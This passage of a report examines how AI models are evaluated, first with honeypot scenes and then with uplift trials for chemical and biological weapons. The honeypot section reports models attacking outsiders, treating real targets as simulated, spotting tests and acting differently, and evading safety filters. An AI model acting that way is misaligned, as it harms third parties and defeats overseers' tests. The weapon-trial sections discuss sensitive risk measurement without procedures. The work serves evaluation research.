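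The statements are an imperfect guide, however. The calculation requires the share of runs that a model takes as real, which evaluators cannot measure directly. For Mythos 5, the result depends heavily on the method used to estimate that share. If the model recognised an alignment test in 2% of runs, its attack rate in the rest was between 59% and 61%. If it recognised one in 45% of runs, as its answers to direct questions suggest, the rate was between 27% and 100%.

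A model's belief that a scenario is real may not be a simple yes or no. Models often treated a service as real at one point in a transcript and as simulated at another. Evaluators can't solve this problem by discarding the runs in which a model suspected a test, because the remaining runs may differ in other ways. For example, they may be the ones with the least tempting bait.

Uncertainty about belief also weakens a clean record. Opus 5.5 attacked nobody in 300 runs, which would normally rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. If it took only 30 of those runs as anything other than an alignment test, the limit for that kind of run would be much looser:

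1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

The 30 is an assumption, since nobody knows the true number. Repeated runs of the same scene are also probably not independent, which would loosen the limit further.

### Scenes that invite misconduct

A honeypot can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Someone who writes a scenario to bring out misconduct may remove every sensible way to finish the job, state the bad option plainly and encourage the model to take it. The scenario may also give the model facts that an agent in real use would have to piece together, as did the self-copying questionnaire that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticised.

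Small changes to a test scenario can have a large effect on a model's behavior. The same version of Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed someone in 11 of 60 runs when it had no particular goal, and in 23 of 60 when its instructions gave it a goal that put results before ethics. The three other goals the researchers tried didn't raise the rate. A test that instructs a model to put results before ethics is partly measuring how well the model follows bad instructions.

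A language model that runs the scene can add pressure that nobody intended. In the sabotage test, AISI had Sonnet 4.5 play the colleagues and told it to look for misalignment. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes turned a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about getting models to solve students' homework instead of teaching them, and the tested models sometimes refused. AISI removed the instruction to look for misalignment from some of its comparison scenes.

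Ordinary use gives a very different impression from honeypots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught the model trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or occasionally to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. Anthropic describes this rate as comparable to Mythos 5's, although Mythos 5 attacked outsiders about 60 times as often as Opus 5 in AISI's scenes.

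The two results are compatible, because most everyday work gives a model no reason to attack anyone. But they show that the rate of misbehaviour in a honeypot is a poor estimate of how often a model misbehaves overall. The monitoring figure is also imperfect, because a monitor can miss misconduct that the model has explained away. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one real incident.

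Rare situations can still matter when a model is widely used. Suppose one task in 100,000 presents a situation like the one in AISI's scenes, and the model attacks in 60% of those cases. A million tasks would then include about ten such situations and lead to about six attacks. The honeypot provides the 60% attack rate, but someone has to estimate separately how often such situations occur.

A scene is also harder to dismiss as contrived when something like it has happened. AISI modelled its hacking scenes on the July incident, in which Mythos 5 wrongly argued that its real targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model has said that its surroundings are simulated. A model that attacks whenever it thinks its targets are simulated will eventually attack real ones, because models sometimes make this claim during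 real work too. The researchers cite a figure from OpenAI of 0.76% of its internal traffic.

### Building scenes from real work

Both problems become smaller if the scene looks like work the model really does. Souly and colleagues tested the realism of their simulation by taking records of AISI staff using Claude Code, running the same tasks through the simulation, and asking models to pick out the simulated version. The best model was right 62% of the time and most scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the simulation imitated everyday work very well.

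The models still found the sabotage scenes more test-like than real work. The bait was unconvincing, although the tools and simulated colleagues were convincing. Better simulation can't fully solve this, because a model might reasonably wonder whether it is being tested whenever someone asks it to weaken its own successor. Anthropic similarly speculates that the most exotic situations might make a model suspicious even if they really happened. In that case, the suspicion in the test would be realistic too.

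Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in scenes at three levels of realism. Some scenes continued or reconstructed real coding sessions from inside the company, some put an invented story into a working computer environment, and some were simulated throughout. The scenes from real sessions aroused the least suspicion. They scored about the same as genuine work on the probes, but markedly higher on the other two measures of awareness.

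OpenAI has used real records on a much larger scale, building a simulation from more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models again rank in the opposite order in AISI's scenes. Replayed everyday tasks are better for estimating how often misconduct occurs in normal use, while honeypots can show how a model behaves in situations too rare or new to appear in the records.

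Evaluators can learn more from a honeypot if they run it at several levels of realism and report how the misconduct rate changes. If misconduct becomes more common as the scene becomes more convincing, the model was probably behaving well because it suspected a test, and the real rate may be higher than any they have measured. If misconduct becomes less common, the less realistic scenes were probably provoking it. A steady rate would be the most reassuring result for the test's validity, provided the changes in realism altered what the model believed. Researchers can practise on a positive control, such as the model in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which researchers trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its internal activity made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

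Sometimes a model is too suspicious for any of this to help, and the evaluator can decline to give a verdict. The same work reports that one outside evaluator did so because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

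## Can planning and computer-based tasks stand in for making a weapon?

A honeypot tests what a model chooses to do. When a person has already decided to make a biological or chemical weapon, evaluators need to know how much a model would help that person. In the safest tests, people or models do no laboratory work and only answer questions, write plans, or work *in silico* (entirely on a computer).

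| Substitute | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert question set | Whether a model knows what a specialist knows | The person who needs help and has to describe the problem |
| Acquisition plan | Whether a person can work out how to obtain what a weapon requires | Real suppliers, payments and customer checks, and everything after them |
| Full attack plan | Whether a person can plan every stage | Carrying out any of it |
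| In silico task | Whether a person or model can do the design and analysis that biologists do on a computer | Finding out whether the result works in a laboratory |

### Question sets

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, created the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well models can help troubleshoot virology experiments. Questions combine text with images and list several statements. In the hardest version, which Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Specialists answering questions in their own fields averaged 22.1%. Anthropic had set that figure as its threshold for concern, and even the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded it.

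A question set is most useful for ruling out danger, because a model that can't answer troubleshooting questions probably can't help a novice fix a failed experiment. Once models outscore specialists, the test can't rule out danger this way, and most tests of this kind have reached that point. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

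A high score is weak evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon, because each question comes with a relevant image and an accurate description of the problem. A novice would have to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it well enough for the model to diagnose it.

Harder questions are also more difficult to grade. Anthropic had 33 questions about biological weapons from staff at the consultancy Deloitte, and would have been concerned if a model beat experts on 27 of them. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18, but Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

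On another set of questions, about unusual biological knowledge, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1. Counting only the best of 30 attempts at each question raised the score to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker who needed to ask the question would not know which of the 30 answers was right.

### Measuring people, models and the two together

A question set tests a model on its own, so it can't show what a person could do with the model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions: a person using only ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model alone, and a person with the model. The uplift ratio U uses only the scores of people with and without the model.

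The model-alone arm makes a further comparison possible, which Vaccaro and colleagues call the synergy ratio:

S = performance of people with the model ÷ the better of people alone and the model alone

If S is above 1, people and the model achieve more together than either does alone. If S is below 1, people get less out of the model than it can produce by itself, and a more skilful user might do better than the people in the trial did.

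U is unreliable when few people succeed without the model. Suppose 5% of novices can do a task alone and 20% can do it with a model, so the true ratio is 4. In a trial with ten people in each group, the chance that nobody in the control group succeeds is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, or 60%

U would then be infinite if even one person succeeded with the model. In a trial this small, an infinite ratio would often result from who happened to take part.

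The ratio also doesn't show how many people a model helps. U is 5 whether success rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%, but the second increase produces a hundred times as many additional successes.

A high baseline causes the opposite problem, because it limits how large U can be. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect. If the control group averages more than 20% of the available marks, U can't reach 5 even if everyone with the model gets full marks. Developers should therefore publish each group's score alongside the ratio, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

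### Written plans

In early 2024, the research organisation RAND published a study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Vaccaro and colleagues list its ratio as 0.94, meaning teams with a model scored slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Each condition had only four to six teams. With five teams per group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is so large that the average team with a model outscores about 98% of teams without one.

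OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study from the same period. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students each did five research tasks, one for each stage of making and releasing a biological weapon. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each task involved a different agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. This precaution was sensible, but it meant the study did not test whether anyone could plan a whole attack.

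Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. None of the differences was significant after OpenAI adjusted for the chance that one of its many comparisons would look significant by luck. OpenAI says in a footnote that the accuracy gain would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. Refusals may partly explain the students' smaller gain.

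By 2025, the results were more worrying. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and Deloitte graded the plans.

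*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) People with access to Claude also made fewer mistakes that would have made the plan fail.

The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but the ratios are imprecise. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, only the Opus 4 result was statistically significant. They also list two ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on acquisition planning, 2.1 from the report released with that model and 1.5 from the later report on Opus 4. That difference of 0.6 between two trials of the same model is more than half the gap between the ratios for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because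 a real attacker would also need materials, persistence and practical skills that are hard to put into words.

### Novices working in silico

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from outside the sciences answered question sets over two months, alternating between using models and not using them. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long computing task, either with or without models. People with access could use several leading models from 2025 and compare their answers.

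Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But they describe the interval as that of an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of successes to failures, rather than success rates. Dividing 17% by 5% gives a U of about 3.4.

The result also depends on how the researchers scored the answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, so U was 5.4. Suppose each question had five statements, and a person judged each one independently. Someone who was right about 55% of individual statements would get all five right 5% of the time, and someone who was right about 77% would do so 27% of the time:

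0.55^5 ≈ 0.05 and 0.77^5 ≈ 0.27

The ratio would be 5.4 for whole questions but only 1.4 for single statements. All-or-nothing scoring better reflects the real danger if one mistake ruins an experiment, while partial credit is better if the person can find the mistake and try again.

Novices using models also beat the specialists' average of 22.2% on this test. The specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison would favour novices who took longer. The question-set results come from only ten people, and some of the study's participants had experience of testing language models, which a typical novice wouldn't have.

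The model-alone arm shows that many participants used the models badly. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%, so S was about 0.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found questions from that exam online, which may explain some of the novices' advantage.

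The advantage disappeared in one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main published paper on the method, which they suggest removed the need to search for it. If so, much of a model's value to a novice may come from finding the right source. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

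Participants were also overconfident. When those using models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. Overconfidence would matter more in a real attempt, because an attacker would have no answer key and might discover a mistake only after weeks of failed work.

### A trial of 527 planners

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, mostly Amazon employees, published one of the largest planning trials so far. Before a model's release, they tested it with 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken some relevant college courses. Each participant played a fictional attacker and wrote a plan involving one type of weapon.

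Gupta and colleagues measured both *generative uplift*, the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, and *revisionist uplift*, its help in improving an existing one. One group planned for six hours with an ordinary search engine, then returned for four hours to revise their plans with the model. Another group had only the search engine and did not return. The remaining participants used the model from the start.

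Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or organised crime rated each plan, and more experts joined when the ratings differed too much. The raters judged how accurate and complete each stage was, and how likely the whole plan was to succeed.

Gupta and colleagues set several conditions in advance, which they call threshold exceedance criteria. The main one, *material uplift*, required at least one measure of plan quality to improve by at least 10% of its scale. That improvement had to be statistically significant for both generative and revisionist uplift. Other criteria covered the quality of the model's instructions and the plans' chances of success. A weapon type exceeded the threshold only if it met all the criteria.

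| Weapon type | Material uplift | Expert-level ratings for the model's instruction | Experts' average estimate that the plan would deliver the weapon | Level needed to meet the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (obtaining and smuggling material) | 17% |

Only radiological weapons met every criterion. Gupta and colleagues report that they then updated the model's content filters and trained it not to give the kinds of help they had found, and that it fell below the thresholds when retested.

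Experts often judged the model's instruction to be as good as a specialist's, even for chemical weapons, where its help did not meet the test for material uplift. A developer who measured only the quality of a model's answers could therefore overestimate how much it helps people plan.

The levels in the last column are harder to defend. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, Gupta and colleagues set the level at the share of known plots that ended with someone using the weapon. This was 214 of 387 chemical plots (55%) but only 3 of 42 radiological ones (7%). The level is therefore lowest where real attackers have failed most often. A plan with a 20% chance of success would pass for a radiological weapon but fall far short for a chemical one.

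The trial also had no group that revised its plans without the model. Participants may have improved their plans on the second day partly because they had four more hours. Requiring generative uplift as well guards against a false alarm caused by the extra time, but requiring both kinds of uplift makes it easier to miss a model that is dangerous in only one way. For at least one weapon type, the two kinds of uplift moved in opposite directions.

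### Controls, graders and missing effects

A trial underestimates uplift if people in the control group also use AI. This has become easy to do by accident, because ordinary search engines now display AI-written answers. Suppose the true success rates are 5% without AI and 20% with it, and a third of the control group gets the full benefit of AI through search. The control group's success rate becomes:

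(2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 10%

The measured ratio would fall from 4 to 2. OpenAI disqualified anyone in its control group who used AI search, and had someone watch the experts' screens. Zhang and colleagues had participants use a search tab without AI answers, but couldn't rule out that some used models elsewhere.

To measure how much language models help in total, evaluators need a control group without any AI. If the control group can use today's AI search, they measure only how much a new model adds to what anyone can already use. Evaluators who use only this second kind of baseline could find little uplift from each new model even as the total help available grew dangerous.

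Grading adds its own errors. Nobody carried out the plans, so nobody can check a grader's estimate that a plan has a 20% chance of success. Gupta and colleagues asked their experts not to mark down short notes if a real attacker could probably fill in the details. This is fair to participants with limited time, but it makes the score depend on what the grader imagines an attacker could do.

Graders may also reward the way models write. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and more often set out in steps. OpenAI suspected that completeness scores rose partly because models write down details that a person would leave out. Graders who don't know which group wrote a plan may still be able to guess from its style.

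The most serious mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Suppose two of ten people succeed without a model and three of ten succeed with it. U is 1.5 and the difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 7. If 20 of 100 succeed without the model and 30 of 100 with it, U is still 1.5 and the difference is still not significant, but the interval narrows to about 0.9 to 2.5. Only the larger trial gives good reason to think the true ratio is below 5.

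Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend an *equivalence test*. Researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. They also recommend samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, and warn that strict adjustments for multiple comparisons can hide real risks. Gupta and colleagues used such an adjustment, so their findings of no material uplift do not prove that uplift was negligible.

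### What better reporting can fix

Outsiders often can't tell which of these problems a trial has. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine results from public evaluations of models on harmful tasks. Only one has public data, and four give no sample size. For four results, some of which also lack a sample size, the only published finding is that the difference was not significant.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. It is designed for question sets and similar benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people, but reporting several of its items would also expose the weaknesses of uplift trials.

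| Weakness | What developers should report under STREAM | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Small samples | The uncertainty in the results, and who was in the human comparison group | Wide confidence intervals |
| Control groups exposed to AI | How researchers obtained the comparison group's performance | Use of AI that researchers didn't detect |
| Graders judging untried plans | Who the graders were, how they worked and how often they agreed | Whether the plans would work |
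| "No significant difference" | Which results would rule a danger in or out, what would disprove the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance | The choice of a harmless level of uplift, and an equivalence test |

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could follow it perfectly and still rely on ten people's plans, but it would have to disclose this, which would make it harder to present a weak trial as strong evidence.

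Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a sample question about a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share these with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report. Readers still couldn't check the details themselves, but they would no longer have to rely entirely on the word of the company that wanted to release the model.

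## What do hands-on laboratory trials add, and how far are they from a real attacker?

A written plan can impress expert graders and still fail in the laboratory. In a hands-on trial, people do the work and an instrument measures the result, for example whether the cells grew, so nobody has to estimate whether the plan would succeed. These trials also test *tacit knowledge*, skill that is hard to write down and mostly learned through practice, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

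A laboratory trial is also a proxy task, because participants have to produce something harmless, but it is closer to the target behaviour than a written plan.

### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an early pilot run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make common bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless substance that the body turns into insulin. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the other five had only the internet.

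Three of the five people with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. The paper gives totals of four with the model and three without it after a second attempt, but it mentions only one extra success among those without it, which would bring their total to two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

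The pilot was more useful for showing how advice goes wrong. An earlier version of the set-up used a ChatGPT model that handled video and speech, and the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A question set would probably miss this kind of error, because answering questions doesn't involve using the equipment.

The paper recommends choosing a task that very few people can finish without AI, which leaves room to measure uplift. But if the task is too hard, almost nobody will finish it with AI either, as happened in the much larger trial that followed.

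### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects. The participants worked in a supervised laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

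The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. People in the model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

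The tasks modelled parts of *reverse genetics*, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease and cannot reproduce by itself. Participants never combined the tasks into a complete procedure.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but nobody told them which methods to use. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

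| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without models (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

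Growing cells showed the clearest sign of a benefit, with 68.8% of the model group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant. That second comparison deserves less weight, because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less alike, and the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons.

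Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group did better on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so the same few people can put their group ahead on many steps.

The control group's result is worrying in its own right, and the uplift ratio alone does not show it. Five people with almost no experience completed all the core tasks in eight weeks using only ordinary internet resources.

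Success also bunched in the same people. Nobody could attempt the virus task without first growing cells, so completing the core sequence came down to the DNA and virus tasks. If success at one had no bearing on success at the other, the control group's rates would give:

18% × 12% ≈ 2.2%, or between one and two people

Five people did it. From the model group's rates, we would expect about two to do it, and four did. Some novices were evidently much better at this work than others, with or without a model, so a trial that reports only the average person's uplift gives little information about the most able ones.

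### What the null result rules out

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

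The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range.) For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is suggestive at best.

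The upper ends of these intervals are more informative than the lack of statistical significance. Both are well below the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues used as their example of a worrying effect. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices like these five times as likely to succeed within eight weeks, but it can't rule out that the models doubled their chance of success.

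### Was the barrier skill or bad advice?

The laboratory result needs explaining because models had greatly improved novices' scores on written biology questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A common explanation is that the hard part of laboratory work is tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't pass on. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale warns that getting a virus takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping. Working out why a delicate experiment failed takes practice as well as reading. Active Site's participants seem to have felt this too, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch people work, more helpful than any single language model.

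In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They belong to a group at SecureBio with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They estimate that a person can learn manual techniques within weeks, even unsupervised, but needs years of experience to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers little protection.

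The trial partly supports them. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control group managed it alone. However, only 12% of that group produced the harmless virus. Either eight weeks of half-days was too short for most people to learn what they needed, or something other than manual skill held them back.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published evidence that something else did. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they went back to the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. This can be done entirely on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

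Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but many had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. In the reanalysis, which was based on what each person used in their last attempt, only 33 had the right pieces, 29 of those also had a workable method, and 12 people succeeded.

The manual work appears less difficult if the 12 successes are counted among 29 people (41%) rather than 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of the failure to models' mistakes, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of these and handle badly written questions much better.

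The finding fits other evidence about the models of that time. In December 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled to design similar pieces of DNA from start to finish, with errors such as putting sequences in the wrong order. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A novice is unlikely to notice that such an answer is wrong.

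How much would perfect advice have helped? If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the result would have been:

60 × 0.41 ≈ 25 people, or 32% of the model group

That is about twice the actual rate and well above the control group's 18%. It is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work. Even among the 29 who had everything right on paper, 17 failed.

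Bad advice better explains why access to models made so little difference than why most people failed, since the control group also did poorly and had no models. Fixing the advice on DNA alone would not have gotten most people through the core sequence. Only 18% of the model group produced the virus, so at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks, unless time saved on the DNA task had helped more of them produce the virus.

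The reanalysis shows that the trial is poor evidence that tacit knowledge is the only barrier. Manual skill still mattered, and poor use of the models may have mattered too. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Yet people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. By contrast, AISI reports that in its own unpublished laboratory studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used the model more did better. It has given no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether its tasks were easier, its models better or its participants more skilled.

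### What newer models might change

The claim that 2026 models give better advice comes from tests of the models themselves. No published trial of this kind seems to have given one of them to laboratory novices, and Rodriguez and colleagues say only that future trials could find greater uplift. In an August statement quoted by Hindustan Times, Anthropic said its Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others.

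Other results are less impressive. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what experiment to run next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge they needed, although a novice wouldn't know which hint to give.

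LabBench comes from a start-up, Gamow Labs, and each agent did each task only once. Its tasks also require more judgement than Active Site's, because they involve choosing the next experiment in an open research project rather than repeating a documented procedure. A model could therefore do badly on LabBench and still guide a novice through standard laboratory work.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a test closer to that routine work, with 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. The test may show whether a model can interpret messy results correctly, but not whether a novice could use that help.

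### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results of the Active Site trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

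| | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected models to help novices considerably, and most also overestimated how well novices would do without them. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could partly be chance.

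The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the results, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them.

The forecasters then considered an imaginary repeat of the trial in 2026, in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the control group completed the core tasks. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%, compared with the original 0.3%. They seem to have thought that a fivefold uplift in these laboratory skills would matter, but that an outbreak also depends on much else.

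These figures show how a careful group of forecasters interpreted the trial. The figures can't validate it as a proxy, because nobody can check whether 0.3% or 0.2% was right. The forecasters also expected only 7% of the model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis attributed much of the failure to mistakes that newer models no longer make.

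### How a real attacker would differ

The trial's conditions differ from a real attempt in ways that push its success rates in both directions.

| In the trial | In a real attempt | Effect on the trial's success rate as a guide |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Possibly someone with training | Too low |
| People working alone, with no outside help | Possibly a team, or advice from strangers | Too low |
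| A ready laboratory with all the materials | The attacker has to find, buy and set up everything | Too high |
| 156 hours over eight weeks, with no study at home | Months or years | Too low |
| Paid volunteers with no wish to cause harm | Someone determined to succeed | Probably too low |
| No need to hide | Secrecy, and suppliers who check their customers | Too high |
| Separate tasks with a simple, harmless virus | A complete procedure with a dangerous pathogen | Too high |
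| No large-scale production or release | Both, for a large attack | Too high |

Adding up the rows doesn't give an answer, because nobody knows how large the effects are. Some effects can also decide the outcome on their own. For example, an attacker who can't obtain the materials fails however much time and motivation they have.

Supplying the materials can affect uplift differently from success. It made the trial easier for everyone, but it also removed a stage where a model might have been useful, as Claude Opus 4 was in Anthropic's planning trial. A laboratory trial that provides the materials can't detect help with obtaining them, so it may understate what a model contributes to the whole attempt.

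Extra time could instead shrink the advantage that models provide. In the trial, models helped partly by making participants faster at growing cells, and a control group might have caught up with another two months. In that case, models would make a patient attacker faster but not much more likely to succeed.

Blocking outside help probably weakened the control group more than the model group. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they couldn't email anyone. A real attacker without a model could ask strangers for advice under a pretext. If that advice is nearly as good as a model's, the trial overstates how much the model adds. But if asking people would expose the attacker, a private chatbot is more useful to them than it was to Active Site's volunteers, who had no need for secrecy.

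The commercial models in the trial would have refused some requests if their classifiers had been on, so the trial may overstate how much those products would help the public. But in late 2025, AISI estimated that publicly downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, were four to eight months behind the leading commercial ones, so anyone could probably have downloaded a model about as capable as those in the trial by mid-2026.

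The largest gap between the trial and a real attack is the choice of virus. Active Site says that adeno-associated virus, which the trial used, is generally thought to be simpler to make than influenza. Most of the forecasters expected success in the trial to correlate strongly with the ability to construct influenza, but this is a judgement, and no ethics board should allow the experiment that would test it. The trial also provides no evidence on whether participants could have produced a pathogen in quantity, kept it infectious or released it.

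### Should trials test experts instead?

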